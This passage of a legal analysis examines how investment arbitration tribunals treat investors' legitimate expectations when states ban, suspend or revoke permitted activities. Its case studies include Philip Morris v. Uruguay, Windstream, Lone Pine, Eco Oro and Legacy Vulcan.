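If taken too broadly, the reasoning would defeat almost every investor's claim, since nearly every industry faces regulation. The facts of *Methanex* were narrower, because environmental rules had created demand for MTBE and California had been considering proposals about it for years before the ban. But the tribunal did not identify a date by which Methanex should have known that MTBE in particular was at risk.

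IISD's *Methanex v. United States* (2011) criticizes the award for making a specific commitment potentially decisive. It argues that rich countries almost never promise not to regulate, while developing countries often do in investment contracts, so the rule leaves poorer countries less freedom to regulate. The imbalance is real, but ignoring those promises would hurt investors who had relied on them and make it harder for poorer countries to offer credible assurances in future.

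Knowing about a risk does not cancel a promise that addresses it. Duke Energy asked for guarantees because it knew about the late payments. The *ACF* tribunal held that an investor can expect a state to keep its commitments even if the investor fears the state might unlawfully break them.

### Warnings and missing permits

In *Mamidoil v. Albania* (2015), the investor lacked permits and had received direct warnings. Mamidoil, a Greek petroleum company, spent about $8 million on an oil depot in the port of Durrës. Soon after it took over the site in September 1999, officials began warning it about missing permits and planned changes to the port. In June 2000 Albania adopted a land-use plan that excluded the depot. It later let the company finish building the depot and operate it, but closed the port to fuel tankers in 2009.

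The majority dismissed the claim. It placed the decisive period between the handover of the site and the start of construction, which it dated to February or March 2000. The first warnings arrived while Mamidoil's expectations were "still not crystallized", a phrase Hammond quotes in *Dissenting Opinion*. The majority also held that the company could not legitimately expect to run a depot without basic permits.

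Hammond, the arbitrator appointed by Mamidoil, replied that the law had not changed during that period and that about 85 percent of the depot was complete when the new plan arrived. According to IISD's *Majority of ICSID tribunal finds no fair and equitable treatment violation* (2015), he thought that building after a warning was only a failure to limit losses and did not forfeit the company's treaty rights. His approach to warnings is more convincing than an all-or-nothing rule, because a warning cannot make earlier spending unreasonable. But it does less to address the permits, which Mamidoil lacked from the start.

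An investor's expectation can survive minor breaches of local law, as it did in *Tecmed* despite the landfill's violations. Lacking a permit that the project legally needs to operate is more serious, and so is hiding facts from the official who gives an assurance, as Thunderbird did.

### A warning between two investments

Suppose a ministry tells a foreign company in writing that its planned chemical plant may operate for fifteen years. The company spends $100 million on the plant in year 0. In year 2 the ministry warns the company in writing that it might ban the process because new research has raised safety concerns. The company spends another $300 million expanding the plant in year 3, and the government bans the process in year 4.

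The first $100 million has the stronger claim, because the company spent it in reliance on the letter and before the warning. The $300 million has a much weaker claim, even though it is three-quarters of the total, because the company knew that the ministry was considering a ban. The likely results change with the facts:

| Change to the facts | The first $100 million | The later $300 million |
|---|---|---|
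| No change | Stronger claim | Weak claim |
| The company signed binding contracts for the expansion in year 1 | Stronger claim | Fairly strong, except for costs it could have avoided after the warning |
| After the warning, the ministry approved the expansion in writing and said it could operate despite the review | Stronger claim | Also strong |
| The warning was only a critical newspaper article | Stronger claim | Uncertain; it depends on how serious and specific the concerns were |
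| The ministry never sent the first letter | Weak claim | Weaker still |

Even the stronger claim could fail if the treaty requires more than a broken promise. A company that wins might not recover exactly what it spent, because the tribunal may instead award what the plant was worth just before the ban.

### Do favorable legal opinions buy protection?

Critics can object that this test rewards the wrong behavior. A company gains useful evidence by paying for a confident legal opinion, but if its directors honestly record that the government might change its mind, the state can use that record against the company. Venezuela tried to do this with Crystallex's candid statements to its shareholders.

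The counterargument is that due diligence is only evidence of what a reasonable investor would have believed. A legal opinion may prove that the investor held an expectation, but it does little to show that the expectation was reasonable if the lawyer missed an important court ruling or did not know the facts. A frank discussion of risk need not defeat a claim, as Crystallex's victory shows. The *ACF* tribunal also thought it unfair to assume that an investor had as much information as the state.

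The objection is still strong in one respect, because an investor can choose which opinions to show the tribunal, and legal privilege may let it withhold the unfavorable ones. Evidence from lenders is therefore valuable, since a bank risking its own money has little reason to want a flattering opinion. In *Kruck*, the bank had relied on the same lawyer as the investor.

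## When a general change in the law defeats the expectation

Governments have to be able to change the law, so even when an investor has shown a reasonable expectation, arbitrators ask whether the reasons for a change justify the harm. A state that made a specific commitment needs very good reasons. Without such a commitment, the investor usually loses unless the change was extreme or the state treated the investor unfairly in some other way.

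### *Saluka* and *El Paso*

The best-known statement of this weighing comes from *Saluka v. Czechia*. Saluka, a Dutch company in the Japanese Nomura group, held a large stake in IPB, one of four big Czech banks with too many bad loans. The government gave financial help to the other three but not to IPB. In June 2000 regulators put IPB into forced administration, and a rival bank took over its business.

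The Saluka tribunal said that no investor could reasonably expect circumstances to stay exactly as they were at the time of investment. It weighed Saluka's expectations against the state's interest in regulating, and held that Saluka could still expect even-handed treatment and decisions with some connection to a rational policy. *Saluka Investments BV v Czech Republic* (Brawn, 2006) notes that the tribunal found a breach of FET but no expropriation. The expropriation claim failed because the state's police powers allowed it to take control of a failing bank. The state breached FET because it had no good reason to help three banks and leave out the fourth. Under FET, a valid public purpose is only one of the factors a tribunal weighs.

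*El Paso v. Argentina* (2011) concerned a much larger change. El Paso, an American energy company, had invested in Argentine power and oil businesses before the financial crisis of 2001 and 2002, when Argentina rewrote many of the rules that affected them. The tribunal thought that no investor could expect the law to stay the same in such a severe crisis, unless the state had made it very specific commitments or "the alteration of the legal framework is total". It then found that the alteration had been total. According to *Arbitrating Climate Transition* (Zhu, 2025), it based this finding on the combined effect of the measures, which had dismantled the legal system Argentina built to attract investors.

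The word "total" is harder to apply to a ban on one activity. If a state bans open-pit mining, its courts, tax law and rules for other industries stay in place, so the state can argue that it has changed only a small part of the framework. The owner of an open-pit mine can answer that the mining rules were the part it relied on. The *El Paso* tribunal did not have to decide between these arguments, because it thought Argentina had changed the whole legal setup for foreign investors.

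### *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*

*Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016) concerned an ordinary health policy rather than emergency measures. Two Swiss companies in the Philip Morris group and their Uruguayan subsidiary, Abal, used a treaty with a free-standing FET clause to challenge two rules on cigarette packs. The first rule, from August 2008, allowed only one version of each brand. Abal could keep selling Marlboro Red but had to drop Marlboro Gold, Blue and Fresh Mint, and the companies said they lost seven of their thirteen products in all. The second rule, a decree of June 2009, required health warnings to cover 80 percent of the front and back of each pack, up from 50 percent.

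Uruguay wanted to stop smokers from believing that some versions of a brand were safer than others. It had already banned words such as "light" and "mild" in 2005. According to the companies, the idea for the single-version rule came from an official who saw shoppers ask for Marlboro "light" and receive Marlboro Gold.

No other country had such a rule, and Uruguay had done no detailed research on its likely effects, but the ICSID tribunal did not require any. The tribunal relied on published studies and the evidence behind the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which Uruguay had joined. It also cited a 2006 American judgment that cigarette makers had deliberately misled people about "light" cigarettes. It reasoned that a country with limited resources could use this shared evidence instead of repeating the work. Uruguay had more direct support for the larger warnings, because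 guidelines under the convention recommended covering more than half of the pack.

The two sides disagreed about whether the rules had worked. Uruguay pointed to a fall in the smoking rate from about 32 percent before the measures to about 23 percent in 2011. The companies replied that legal cigarette sales had declined roughly as a research firm had forecast in 2008. The tribunal did not decide the question, because it judged a measure by whether it was reasonable when the state adopted it.

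The tribunal also thought that arbitrators should show governments "great deference" on matters such as public health. It asked only whether requiring warnings to cover 80 percent of the pack was "entirely lacking in justification or wholly disproportionate", not whether 60 or 75 percent would have been enough. Officials had considered 90 percent and chosen 80, apparently to leave some space for branding.

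The companies had no specific commitment from Uruguay, and the tribunal held that general legislation does not create an expectation that the law will stay the same. It still checked whether Uruguay had gone beyond an "acceptable margin of change", a phrase the companies had taken from *El Paso*. The tribunal did not say how wide the margin was, but found that Uruguay had stayed within it because the rules had done Abal little harm. Abal's gross profit was higher in every year from 2009 to 2013, except 2010, than it had been before 2008. The tribunal added that sellers of a product as harmful as cigarettes could only have expected stricter regulation, and that a state may be the first to try a new rule.

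The tribunal dismissed every claim, and Philip Morris had to pay $7 million toward Uruguay's legal costs, according to IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*.

The ICSID tribunal in *Philip Morris* assessed the harm to Abal's business as a whole, not to each product Abal had withdrawn. Uruguay had compared Abal to the owner of thirteen buildings who can no longer use seven of them because of asbestos. Assessing the whole business helps a state against a company with many products, but not against one whose only product the state has banned. The case is therefore a weaker guide to measures that close a whole business, although its reasoning about harmful products would still help the state.

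In *Concurring and Dissenting Opinion*, Born (2016), the arbitrator appointed by the companies, disagreed about the single-version rule. He pointed out that the rule was missing from a draft of July 25, 2008, appeared without explanation in a draft three days later, and went to the minister on August 1. Uruguay produced no minutes or studies about it. Born also thought the rule was badly targeted, because it banned packs with a seasonal design, which mislead nobody about health, but let a local competitor sell similar packs in lighter colors under separate brand names. Uruguay already prohibited misleading packaging, so in his view the new rule added only a ban on packaging that did not mislead.

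His account of how officials made the rule is convincing, and even the majority called the paper trail "exiguous". His argument that the rule added nothing is less convincing. Under the older law, officials would have had to show that a particular pack misled people, and the company could then have redesigned it. A flat rule removes the need to prove this for each pack, though it also prohibits some harmless ones.

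Born dissented on the ground that the rule was arbitrary, an objection that did not depend on a broken expectation. He accepted the 80 percent requirement, but thought Uruguay had denied the companies justice because its highest courts had contradicted each other about whether the law allowed it.

### Purpose, equal treatment and procedure

Nearly every government can name a public purpose, so the purpose alone seldom decides a claim. A state has a stronger defense if its officials had evidence before they acted, because this suggests that they acted for the reason they gave. Uruguay could rely on foreign evidence because scientists agreed that smoking kills. A state responding to a newer or more disputed risk would probably have to show more of its own reasoning, though it would not have to prove that it was right.

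A law that covers a whole industry is easier to defend than a decision about one company, because officials are less likely to have designed it to hurt that company. This advantage shrinks if only one company meets the law's criteria, for example if a law bans chemical plants above a certain size and the country has only one plant that large.

An otherwise sound policy can still breach fair and equitable treatment if it discriminates, as in *Saluka*. The investor has to show that the state treated a comparable company better without a good reason. Philip Morris could not do this, because both rules applied to every cigarette maker. It also argued that Uruguay had enlarged the warnings to punish a competitor for its new brands, but the ICSID tribunal found that the evidence did not support this.

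Fair procedure matters most when a measure affects only a few investors. A ministry should usually give a company a hearing before revoking its permit, but a parliament does not normally have to hear every company before it passes a law. Even for general laws, consultation and published reasons make it easier for the government to show that its policy was not a pretext. Inconsistent treatment helps the investor, because a government that closes one plant for safety reasons but lets an identical plant continue will have to explain why.

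### New rules for the future and rights already earned

In the strict sense, a law is retroactive if it changes the legal result of something already finished, for example by taking back a subsidy for electricity that a plant has already delivered. Investors often also call a law retroactive because it reduces the value of something they have already built, but most of these laws change only what the investor may do from now on. Uruguay, for example, did not fine Abal for packs it had sold in 2007.

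Investors have a much better claim against a strictly retroactive law. A plant owner, for example, has already done what the state was paying for and can't adjust to a rule that did not exist at the time. Some tribunals objected to Spain's clawback of past renewable energy income for this reason. WFW's *Regulatory Expropriation and Legislative Change* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns states to take particular care with retroactive levies and windfall taxes.

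The table lists measures a government might take against gas-fired power and shows how each would affect the foreign owner of a plant that opened five years ago. The owner has no specific commitment from the government, and the treaty protecting its investment has a free-standing FET clause.

| Measure | What it changes | The owner's likely position |
|---|---|---|
| No permits for new gas plants | Nothing at the existing plant | No claim |
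| Stricter emission limits from next year | The cost of future operation | Weak, unless the limits are wholly disproportionate |
| All gas plants must close in fifteen years | Future use of an existing asset | Weak to uncertain, depending on how much of its cost the owner can recover first |
| All gas plants must close next month | The same, with no time to adjust | Fairly strong, unless there is an emergency |
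| Owners must repay subsidies they lawfully received | Income already earned | Strong |

A law that closes an existing plant is hard to classify because it applies only to the future, but the owner has already spent the money and can recover it only by running the plant.

A transition period makes a closure fairer, though it helps some owners more than others. In 2019 the Netherlands passed a law to end coal-fired power generation by 2030. Uniper, a German energy company, argued that it would have to close a plant with a forty-year life twenty-six years early. The owner of a thirty-year-old plant would have lost very little under the same law. The Dutch government thought the transition was fair without further compensation. It said owners could switch to other fuels and could have foreseen limits on carbon dioxide since 2005. This reasoning appears in a passage that Zhu reproduces from a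 parallel claim by RWE, another German company.

### How drastic a change must be

The tribunal in *Scholz v. Morocco* (2022) stated the test in demanding terms. Scholz, a German company, had invested in a steel business in Morocco. Morocco then abolished a tax exemption and restricted exports. The company had no stabilization clause or other specific commitment, so it relied on the general law in force when it invested.

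For an investor's claim to succeed, the tribunal in Scholz's case required that the state had created the legal framework to attract investment to the sector, and that the framework had determined the investor's decision, according to IISD's *Clarification of the legitimate expectations of investors* (2024). The later change also had to be disproportionate to its aim and unjustified by any legitimate public interest. Scholz lost, even though a 2007 finance law had set the tax exemption for five years. The tribunal held that a fixed period in a statute was not a promise to leave the exemption alone until the period ended.

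*Scholz* is stricter on this point than some of the renewable energy awards, including *Charanne v. Spain*. It required the change to be both disproportionate and unjustified, whereas under *Charanne* a disproportionate change might be enough by itself. Taken literally, the *Scholz* test would let a state destroy an industry for a very small public benefit, because the benefit would provide some justification. A tribunal could avoid that result by treating a grossly disproportionate measure as unjustified for that reason alone.

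IISD also points out that FET already protects investors from disproportionate and unjustified measures. An investor that received no promise from the government therefore gains little by adding that it expected not to face such a measure, and has good reason to concentrate on what was wrong with the measure itself.

The result may depend more on how strictly a tribunal applies proportionality than on which of these formulas it adopts. A strict tribunal asks whether the state could have achieved its aim with less harm to the investor. RWE argued that the Netherlands could have strengthened emissions trading instead of banning coal. It also said that about half of the emissions the ban saved would reappear in other EU countries. An investor can almost always suggest such an alternative, so a strict test would put many climate and health laws at risk. Under the much more lenient test in *Philip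 Morris*, the state loses only if its choice was wholly out of proportion.

### A proposal for coal phase-outs

By the end of 2023, 84 countries had promised to phase out coal power or to build no new coal plants without carbon capture. Zhu, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argues that the usual test does not suit such policies. Several tribunals have protected investors from radical changes in the law even without a specific commitment, but a coal phase-out has to be radical to work.

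Under the proposal, a tribunal would first enforce any specific assurance the investor had relied on, such as a stabilization clause. General public statements in favor of coal would not count. Without a specific assurance, the phase-out would breach neither FET nor the rule on indirect expropriation unless it discriminated against foreign investors because of their nationality. Tribunals would not review whether the phase-out was reasonable or proportionate.

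Zhu supports this with awards about countries leaving communism, such as *Parkerings v. Lithuania*, in which tribunals thought investors should have expected the law to change. On this argument, the energy transition is a similar but worldwide period of change. The proposal also draws on the principle that polluters should pay for the damage they cause. If owners of coal plants could always count on compensation, they would have less reason to stop investing in coal.

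The comparison with Lithuania supports only part of the proposal. An investor who should have expected new laws can't complain merely because the law changed, but it may still expect the government to make and apply the new laws fairly. The discrimination test could also be very weak. RWE said that every coal plant operator in the Netherlands was foreign, so there was no Dutch operator whose treatment it could compare with its own.

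Alberta's coal phase-out raises a different problem with the test. The province agreed to pay three local power companies C$1.36 billion over fourteen years, but paid nothing to Westmoreland, an American company whose mines supplied coal. Zhu would accept this, because Alberta distinguished between power plants and mines, not between nationalities. The *Saluka* tribunal, however, looked for any unjustifiable distinction, so Westmoreland might have had an argument under that approach. Westmoreland's own tribunal dismissed the claim for lack of jurisdiction and never decided the point.

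Holder's more modest proposal, in *Defending Climate Action in Investor-State Dispute Settlement (ISDS)*, would let states rely on a right to regulate even under treaties that do not mention one, but only for reasonable measures linked to cutting emissions. It would keep some of the review that Zhu would remove.

### Does the 2025 climate opinion make regulation foreseeable?

On July 23, 2025, the International Court of Justice concluded in an advisory opinion that states have binding duties under both treaties and customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate. States can now cite these duties to argue that investors should expect climate laws.

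Turmanauli and Louvet du Halgouët (2026), in *The Thin Line Between State Regulation and Investor Protection*, think this argument is strong for investments made after the opinion but are more cautious about earlier ones. The court said it was clarifying existing duties, but several states had disputed during the proceedings whether those duties existed or how far they went. A government that told the court it had no such duty would find it awkward to argue against an investor that the duty had been obvious for years.

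Even for new investments, the opinion makes regulation foreseeable only in general terms, because the court left states broad discretion over how to meet their duties. A company that builds a gas plant in 2026 should expect stricter rules at some point, but it can't tell from the opinion whether these will be a carbon tax, an efficiency standard or a ban in 2035. The host state's own plans and draft laws are much better evidence of what the company should have expected. Turmanauli and Louvet du Halgouët also warn that a state could use climate policy as cover for protectionism, so they expect tribunals to keep examining whether a measure was transparent, proportionate and non-discriminatory.

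### Who should pay when policy reverses?

If the opinion and the coal proposal together defeated most claims, governments could pass the cost of policy reversals on to the companies they had invited. Uniper said that successive Dutch governments had encouraged its coal plant, sped up the permits and made sure the grid could take its electricity, and that the government had officially expected coal to remain in use until at least 2050. Its claim ended before a tribunal could rule on the merits, but if its account is right, the Dutch public wanted the plant when energy security was the priority, and Uniper had to bear the loss when that priority changed.

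The tribunal in *Quasar de Valores v. Russia* (2012) had some sympathy for this kind of argument. In a passage that Born quotes, it suggested that a treaty might not let a state place a very heavy burden on a foreign investor for the benefit of "a national community of which the investor is not a member". Foreign companies can't vote, and they may have less political influence than local ones. A government that never has to pay for a reversal also has less reason to be careful about what it encourages.

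But compensation also creates bad incentives, since companies may keep building plants they expect a government to close. It can also give foreign owners money that local owners of identical plants do not receive. And a large investor can often charge more to cover the risk.

These arguments support limited compensation better than full compensation or none. When officials courted a particular project and then closed it abruptly, it is hard to justify leaving the owner with the whole loss. It is also hard to justify compensating the owner for profits up to 2050, or for money it spent after the government began to discuss a ban. A tribunal could therefore find a breach only when the state had encouraged that project and given too little time to adjust, and could limit damages to costs that the owner could not have recovered before the closure. Under this approach, a company that bought an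 old coal plant while parliament was debating the phase-out would receive nothing.

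## What tribunals decided about bans, moratoria and revoked permits

Ontario, Quebec and Colombia each stopped a kind of energy or mining project that they had earlier licensed or encouraged, and foreign investors sued each time. Mexico faced a similar claim over quarries near its Caribbean coast. All four governments stopped the activity itself, which goes further than cutting a subsidy. Investors won some of these cases, but no investor recovered much more than a twentieth of what it had claimed.

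### *Windstream I*: a moratorium for research

In 2009 Ontario passed a law to promote renewable energy and set up a feed-in tariff. Windstream, a Delaware company managed by a New York private equity firm, planned a 300-megawatt wind farm in Lake Ontario, off Wolfe Island. In 2010 its Canadian subsidiary signed a contract to sell the electricity to the Ontario Power Authority, a public body, at a fixed price for 20 years. Windstream put up a CAD 6 million deposit.

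The company still needed permits and the right to use public land under the lake. In June 2010 the province proposed to keep turbines at least five kilometers from the shore, but it did not finalize the rule. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2016), one official wrote to another on January 24, 2011, that the energy minister wanted Ontario to respect the contract and let the project proceed. Eighteen days later the province imposed a moratorium on all offshore wind.

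On February 11, the province announced that it would not proceed with offshore wind. In a conference call that day, officials told Windstream that there were gaps in the science on wind farms in freshwater lakes, and that its project could go ahead once the studies were complete. When Ian Baines, speaking for the company, said he was hearing that the government had terminated the project, a Power Authority official replied, "No you are not hearing that."

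Talks about the contract continued into 2012. The Power Authority gave up one of its rights to end the contract and accepted that the moratorium excused Windstream's delay, but it refused to let the company build a solar project instead. The provincial government rejected a proposal to treat the wind farm as a research project, which would have left the moratorium in place while the company helped answer the scientific questions. By May 2012 the delay had lasted so long that the Power Authority could end the contract under another clause, and the project could no longer attract financing.

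Windstream sued under NAFTA for expropriation, unfair treatment and discrimination. It argued that the moratorium was arbitrary and broke Ontario's commitments to the company. Canada answered that Windstream had always known the rules were unfinished and the science was uncertain.

The NAFTA tribunal did not consider the moratorium itself, or the process leading to it, wrongful. Ontario could have been more open with a company that was still spending money, but the province had a "genuine policy concern" about the lack of science to support an exclusion zone. The arbitrators accepted that electricity prices and a coming election had also influenced the decision, but were not persuaded that these were the main reasons.

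The tribunal found a breach in how Ontario acted after the halt. The province had justified the halt by the need for research but then did relatively little. Some studies never started because they had no funding, and Canada's lawyers confirmed at the hearing that Ontario planned no more. The government also left the negotiations to the Power Authority and gave it no instructions, although it had the power to instruct it. In the tribunal's view, Ontario had created the "legal and contractual limbo" Windstream was in and could have ended it.

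The tribunal said Ontario could have finished the scientific research promptly, written the missing rules and revived the contract. Alternatively, it could have removed offshore wind from its renewable energy rules and terminated the contract in accordance with the law. The second option would also have ended the project, so the tribunal objected to Ontario's indecision, not to the loss of the wind farm. It gave Ontario a "reasonable period of time" to choose but did not say how long that was.

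The Windstream tribunal made this finding under NAFTA's strict version of FET, so it is more useful to investors than a similar finding under a free-standing clause would be. It is less useful as authority on expectations, because the tribunal did not treat the moratorium as a broken promise even though Windstream had a signed contract with a stated price, about as specific a commitment as a developer can get. The contract mattered because it made the uncertainty so harmful to Windstream.

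The expropriation claim failed because the contract was formally still in force and Windstream could still get its deposit back. The tribunal gave more weight to the deposit, which it called substantial compared with the value of the whole investment. That reasoning is hard to accept, because the tribunal valued the investment at about CAD 31 million and the CAD 6 million deposit was only about a fifth of that.

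Windstream asked for about CAD 475 million and received about CAD 25 million. It wanted the profits of a finished wind farm, but the tribunal based the award on what buyers had paid for projects at a similarly early stage. The tribunal then subtracted the deposit, because Windstream still had a right to it.

### *Windstream II*: the halt continues

The moratorium stayed in place after the award. Windstream says it left the case expecting the project to proceed, partly because Canada had told the tribunal that the project had a future. It looked for new investors and asked for talks with the province and the Independent Electricity System Operator, which had taken over from the Power Authority. In February 2020 the System Operator terminated the contract.

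Windstream then sued again, for between CAD 291 million and CAD 333 million. The first tribunal had rejected expropriation partly because the contract still existed, which was no longer true. The company also argued that Ontario had promised in 2011 to "freeze" the contract, then prolonged the moratorium knowing that this would let the System Operator cancel the contract.

The tribunal accepted jurisdiction over Windstream Energy's claims against Canada and found them admissible, but rejected them all. It found no expropriation, no further unfair treatment and no failure by Canada to supervise the System Operator. It awarded no additional damages and left each side to pay its own legal costs. Transnational Dispute Management's *Windstream Energy LLC USA v The Government of Canada* (2026) reproduces parts of the corrected award of April 20, 2026.

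The ruling that the first tribunal's findings of fact bound both sides was central, because it prevented Windstream from rearguing events before September 2016. Windstream had to show that Canada had done something new and wrongful since then, and that this had caused a new loss. But the first tribunal had already found that by May 2012 the project could no longer be financed, which made it hard to show that Windstream had lost the same project again eight years later.

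The earlier damages award made this harder. The first tribunal had valued the investment at about CAD 31 million and awarded that amount less the deposit. Under the contract, the System Operator could not terminate for prolonged delay without returning the deposit. Once Windstream had both the award and the deposit, it had the full value of its investment as assessed by the first tribunal.

Ontario had never promised to revive Windstream's contract. The first tribunal had written that the parties could still revive it and adjust it to the moratorium, which gave Windstream's position some support, but the tribunal was describing an option open to both sides. Treating an earlier award as a new assurance would also let an investor collect damages for a project and then claim for it again whenever the state declined to restart it.

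Windstream could still sue in December 2020 only because USMCA allowed NAFTA claims over older investments for another three years. An American company cannot bring such a claim against Canada over a new halt.

### *Lone Pine*: a permit revoked by statute

Quebec ended its own uncertainty much faster. Lone Pine, an oil and gas company incorporated in Delaware and run from Calgary, had an interest in several exploration permits in the province's Utica shale. One covered about 11,600 hectares beneath the St. Lawrence River. The company hoped to reach the gas by drilling down from the shore, then sideways under the riverbed, and fracturing the rock.

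Public opposition to shale gas grew in Quebec during 2010. A provincial study of the St. Lawrence estuary raised doubts about drilling there, and in early 2011 the province's environmental hearings agency called for a fuller assessment of the industry. In June 2011 the legislature passed a law that revoked, without compensation, every permit for oil and gas under the river west of Anticosti Island.

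Lone Pine initially claimed CAD 250 million under NAFTA, then lowered the amount. It argued that Quebec had acted for political reasons, that the estuary study covered waters far downstream of its permit area, and that no one had shown that drilling from land, deep below the riverbed, would harm the river. It also argued that a government that had issued a valid permit could not cancel it without paying compensation.

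In 2022 a majority of the tribunal dismissed the case. It accepted that the legislature had acted in good faith to protect a river of great importance to the province, and that the law applied to every permit holder in the area, Canadian or foreign. Lone Pine had received no promise that the riverbed would stay open to drilling, and an exploration permit did not assure it of production. The majority did not require Quebec to have a study of the exact stretch of river where the company wanted to drill.

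David Haigh, the arbitrator Lone Pine had appointed, dissented, mainly over the refusal to compensate. He could accept that Quebec was free to close the river to drilling, but not that it could fairly cancel a right the company had lawfully acquired and pay nothing for it.

This argument has some force, particularly because the statute ruled out payment for everybody, including holders that could prove real losses. Quebec itself set aside money for permit holders in 2022, when it ended oil and gas exploration in the whole province. But the argument would apply to almost any ban, since almost any ban takes away something that somebody lawfully held. If that were enough for liability, a state's police powers would protect only bans on activities that nobody had yet started. Repaying the cost of the exploration would have been a fair compromise for Quebec's legislature to adopt, but it is harder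 to find a duty to do so in NAFTA's minimum standard.

### *Eco Oro*: a breach with no damages

Colombia's *páramos* are high, wet grasslands in the Andes that store much of the country's water. Eco Oro, a Canadian company then called Greystar, explored for gold for years near the Santurbán *páramo*. In 2007 it signed a concession contract that covered exploration and, if it obtained an environmental license, extraction, but it never obtained one.

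In 2010 Colombia banned mining in the *páramos*, but the ban depended on official boundaries, and the government did not draw the one at Santurbán until December 2014. The boundary included exceptions for some existing titles, and in February 2016 Colombia's Constitutional Court struck down such exceptions. That August the national mining agency told Eco Oro that the company had lost about half of its concession area. In 2017 the court annulled the boundary because the government had not properly consulted the people affected, and ordered a new one. Colombia had still not drawn it when the tribunal ruled in 2021.

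Eco Oro claimed about $696 million under the Canada-Colombia trade agreement, which ties FET to the minimum standard of treatment. The company said Colombia had granted the concession and encouraged the project for years, so it could expect to mine the whole area if it met the legal conditions.

The three arbitrators split twice. A majority found no expropriation. An annex to the agreement says that non-discriminatory measures to protect the environment are not indirect expropriation except in rare circumstances, and the majority thought Colombia had used its police powers in good faith. Horacio Grigera Naón, whom Eco Oro had appointed, disagreed.

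On FET he was in the majority with the president, Juliet Blanch. They accepted that Eco Oro had a legitimate expectation based on its concession and on how the authorities had treated the project. They objected most to the authorities' inconsistency and delay. Agencies took different positions on where mining was allowed, and the company spent years not knowing how much of its land the ban covered. This resembles the limbo in *Windstream I*, except that Colombia never fixed the limits of its own ban.

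Philippe Sands, Colombia's appointee, dissented on FET. He thought the majority had set the threshold for a breach too low for a treaty that guarantees only the minimum standard of treatment. In his view, a company that wanted to mine next to a fragile source of drinking water should have expected tighter environmental protection. He did not think Colombia's confusion was grossly unfair when it was trying to apply a difficult environmental policy under the supervision of its own courts.

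Sands is more persuasive about Eco Oro's expectations than about Colombia's delay. The company had no license, and from 2010 it knew that part of its land might be off limits, so it could hardly expect to mine all of it. But Colombia chose to make the ban depend on a map. Scientific uncertainty can explain why a careful map takes time, but not why state agencies gave the company conflicting signals while it waited.

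Colombia also relied on the agreement's environmental exception, under which nothing in the agreement prevents a state from taking measures necessary to protect life or health. The majority read the exception as allowing the measure without removing the duty to compensate. Canada, Eco Oro's home state, had told the tribunal that if the exception applies, there is no breach and no compensation is owed. Canada's reading is better. Colombia could have kept its ban even without the exception, so on the majority's reading the clause has almost no effect in a claim for money.

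In July 2024 the tribunal awarded Eco Oro no damages. The company had proved unfair treatment, but not that this treatment caused it to lose a mine. It still needed the environmental license, and a government that acted promptly and consistently might have refused that license or drawn the same boundary earlier.

### Other claims over the Colombian ban

Red Eagle, another Canadian company that held gold titles in the same highlands without an environmental license, sued under the same agreement and lost in February 2024. The majority found that Red Eagle had no acquired right to extract gold from the *páramo*, so the ban had not taken one away. It also did not find Colombia's conduct bad enough to breach FET. Sands, who sat on this tribunal too, was in the majority this time. Colombia also defeated a claim by Galway Gold, later renamed Montauk Metals, in 2024.

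These results make the 2021 decision in *Eco Oro* look like the exception. Eco Oro had been in Santurbán much longer than the other companies, and officials had treated its project as one of national importance. But the ban, the treaty and the missing license were the same, and the outcome depended partly on which of two party-appointed arbitrators persuaded the president. Haigh, Sands and Grigera Naón all dissented in favor of the side that had appointed them. Companies and governments therefore take a risk if they treat any one of these awards as a settled rule, even in another case about the same mountain range.

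### *Legacy Vulcan*: three lots and one payment

The Legacy Vulcan award, which ICSID published on September 9, 2026, concerned a business that was already operating. Legacy Vulcan belongs to Vulcan Materials, the largest American producer of crushed stone. Its Mexican company, Calica, quarried limestone near Playa del Carmen, Quintana Roo. The project had three lots, and Mexican authorities stopped each one in a different way.

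Legacy Vulcan argued in a pleading that Mexico had committed in 2014 agreements to "take all necessary actions" to change the zoning at La Adelita so that the company could quarry there. It said it did not have to prove the agreements were legally binding, because it had reasonably relied on them and Mexico had gone back on them without a valid reason. At El Corchalito, the federal environmental enforcement agency closed the quarry in January 2018. The last lot, La Rosita, also held the processing plant. According to a later pleading published by Transnational Dispute Management, President López Obrador announced on May 2, 2022, that he had ordered La Rosita to shut. Inspectors accompanied by more than thirty armed marines sealed the site that day.

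The tribunal awarded $15.8 million plus interest, only for the January 2018 closure. SinEmbargo's *México mantiene diálogo abierto con Vulcan, asegura Economía* (2026) gives the size of the claim as $1.529 billion before interest and costs, while Mexico's economy ministry puts the maximum at more than $1.9 billion. The award is about 1 percent of the first figure and a slightly smaller share of the second.

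Each side has described the award in its own favor. The ministry, quoted in Mexico Solidarity Media's *Vulcan Uses Two More Companies to Sue Mexico Again, Economy Secretariat Says* (2026), says only one of the challenged measures was incompatible with NAFTA. Vulcan Materials Company says in *International Tribunal Decision Confirms Mexico Violated International Law* (2026) that the authorities misused their regulatory powers to target it and denied it a meaningful chance to defend itself.

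The company's account of the number of breaches is more accurate, because the tribunal also found breaches for which it awarded no damages, as Mealey's reported. The company's claim that the decision confirms discrimination is more doubtful. According to a summary in Holland & Knight's *In the Headlines* (2026), the constitutional lawyer Margarita Ríos-Farjat told the newspaper Reforma that Mexico had defeated the argument that it treated Vulcan worse than its Mexican competitors. But the company says the tribunal refused to hear Mexico's counterclaims for environmental damage.

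People living near the quarries had opposed them for decades. A Mayan leader, Quetzal Tzab González, submitted a brief to the tribunal on behalf of affected communities, according to *American Mining Corporation Wins Partial Victory in Lawsuit Against Mexico* (2026), a commentary that strongly favors Mexico. Local groups credit the campaign with getting their views into the record. It is harder to say whether it changed the result, since a tribunal can accept that a quarry causes harm and still find that an agency closed it unfairly.

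Vulcan says the tribunal did not rule on the 2022 shutdown, the occupation of its port in March 2023 or a September 2024 decree that restricted the use of its land. In November 2026 it applied to annul the part of the award that limited its damages. Two Dutch subsidiaries have also started a new case, under the treaty between Mexico and the Netherlands, over government actions from 2022 to 2025. This case could matter more than the first because it covers the closure of the last working lot and its plant, and Mexico will find it harder to present an order that the president announced in person as routine enforcement.

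### What separates the wins from the losses

None of these tribunals held a state liable merely because it had stopped an activity it once allowed. Ontario's moratorium and Quebec's revocation were lawful in themselves, and even the *Eco Oro* majority accepted that Colombia could protect the *páramo*. The investors that won did so because of how officials behaved before or after the decision.

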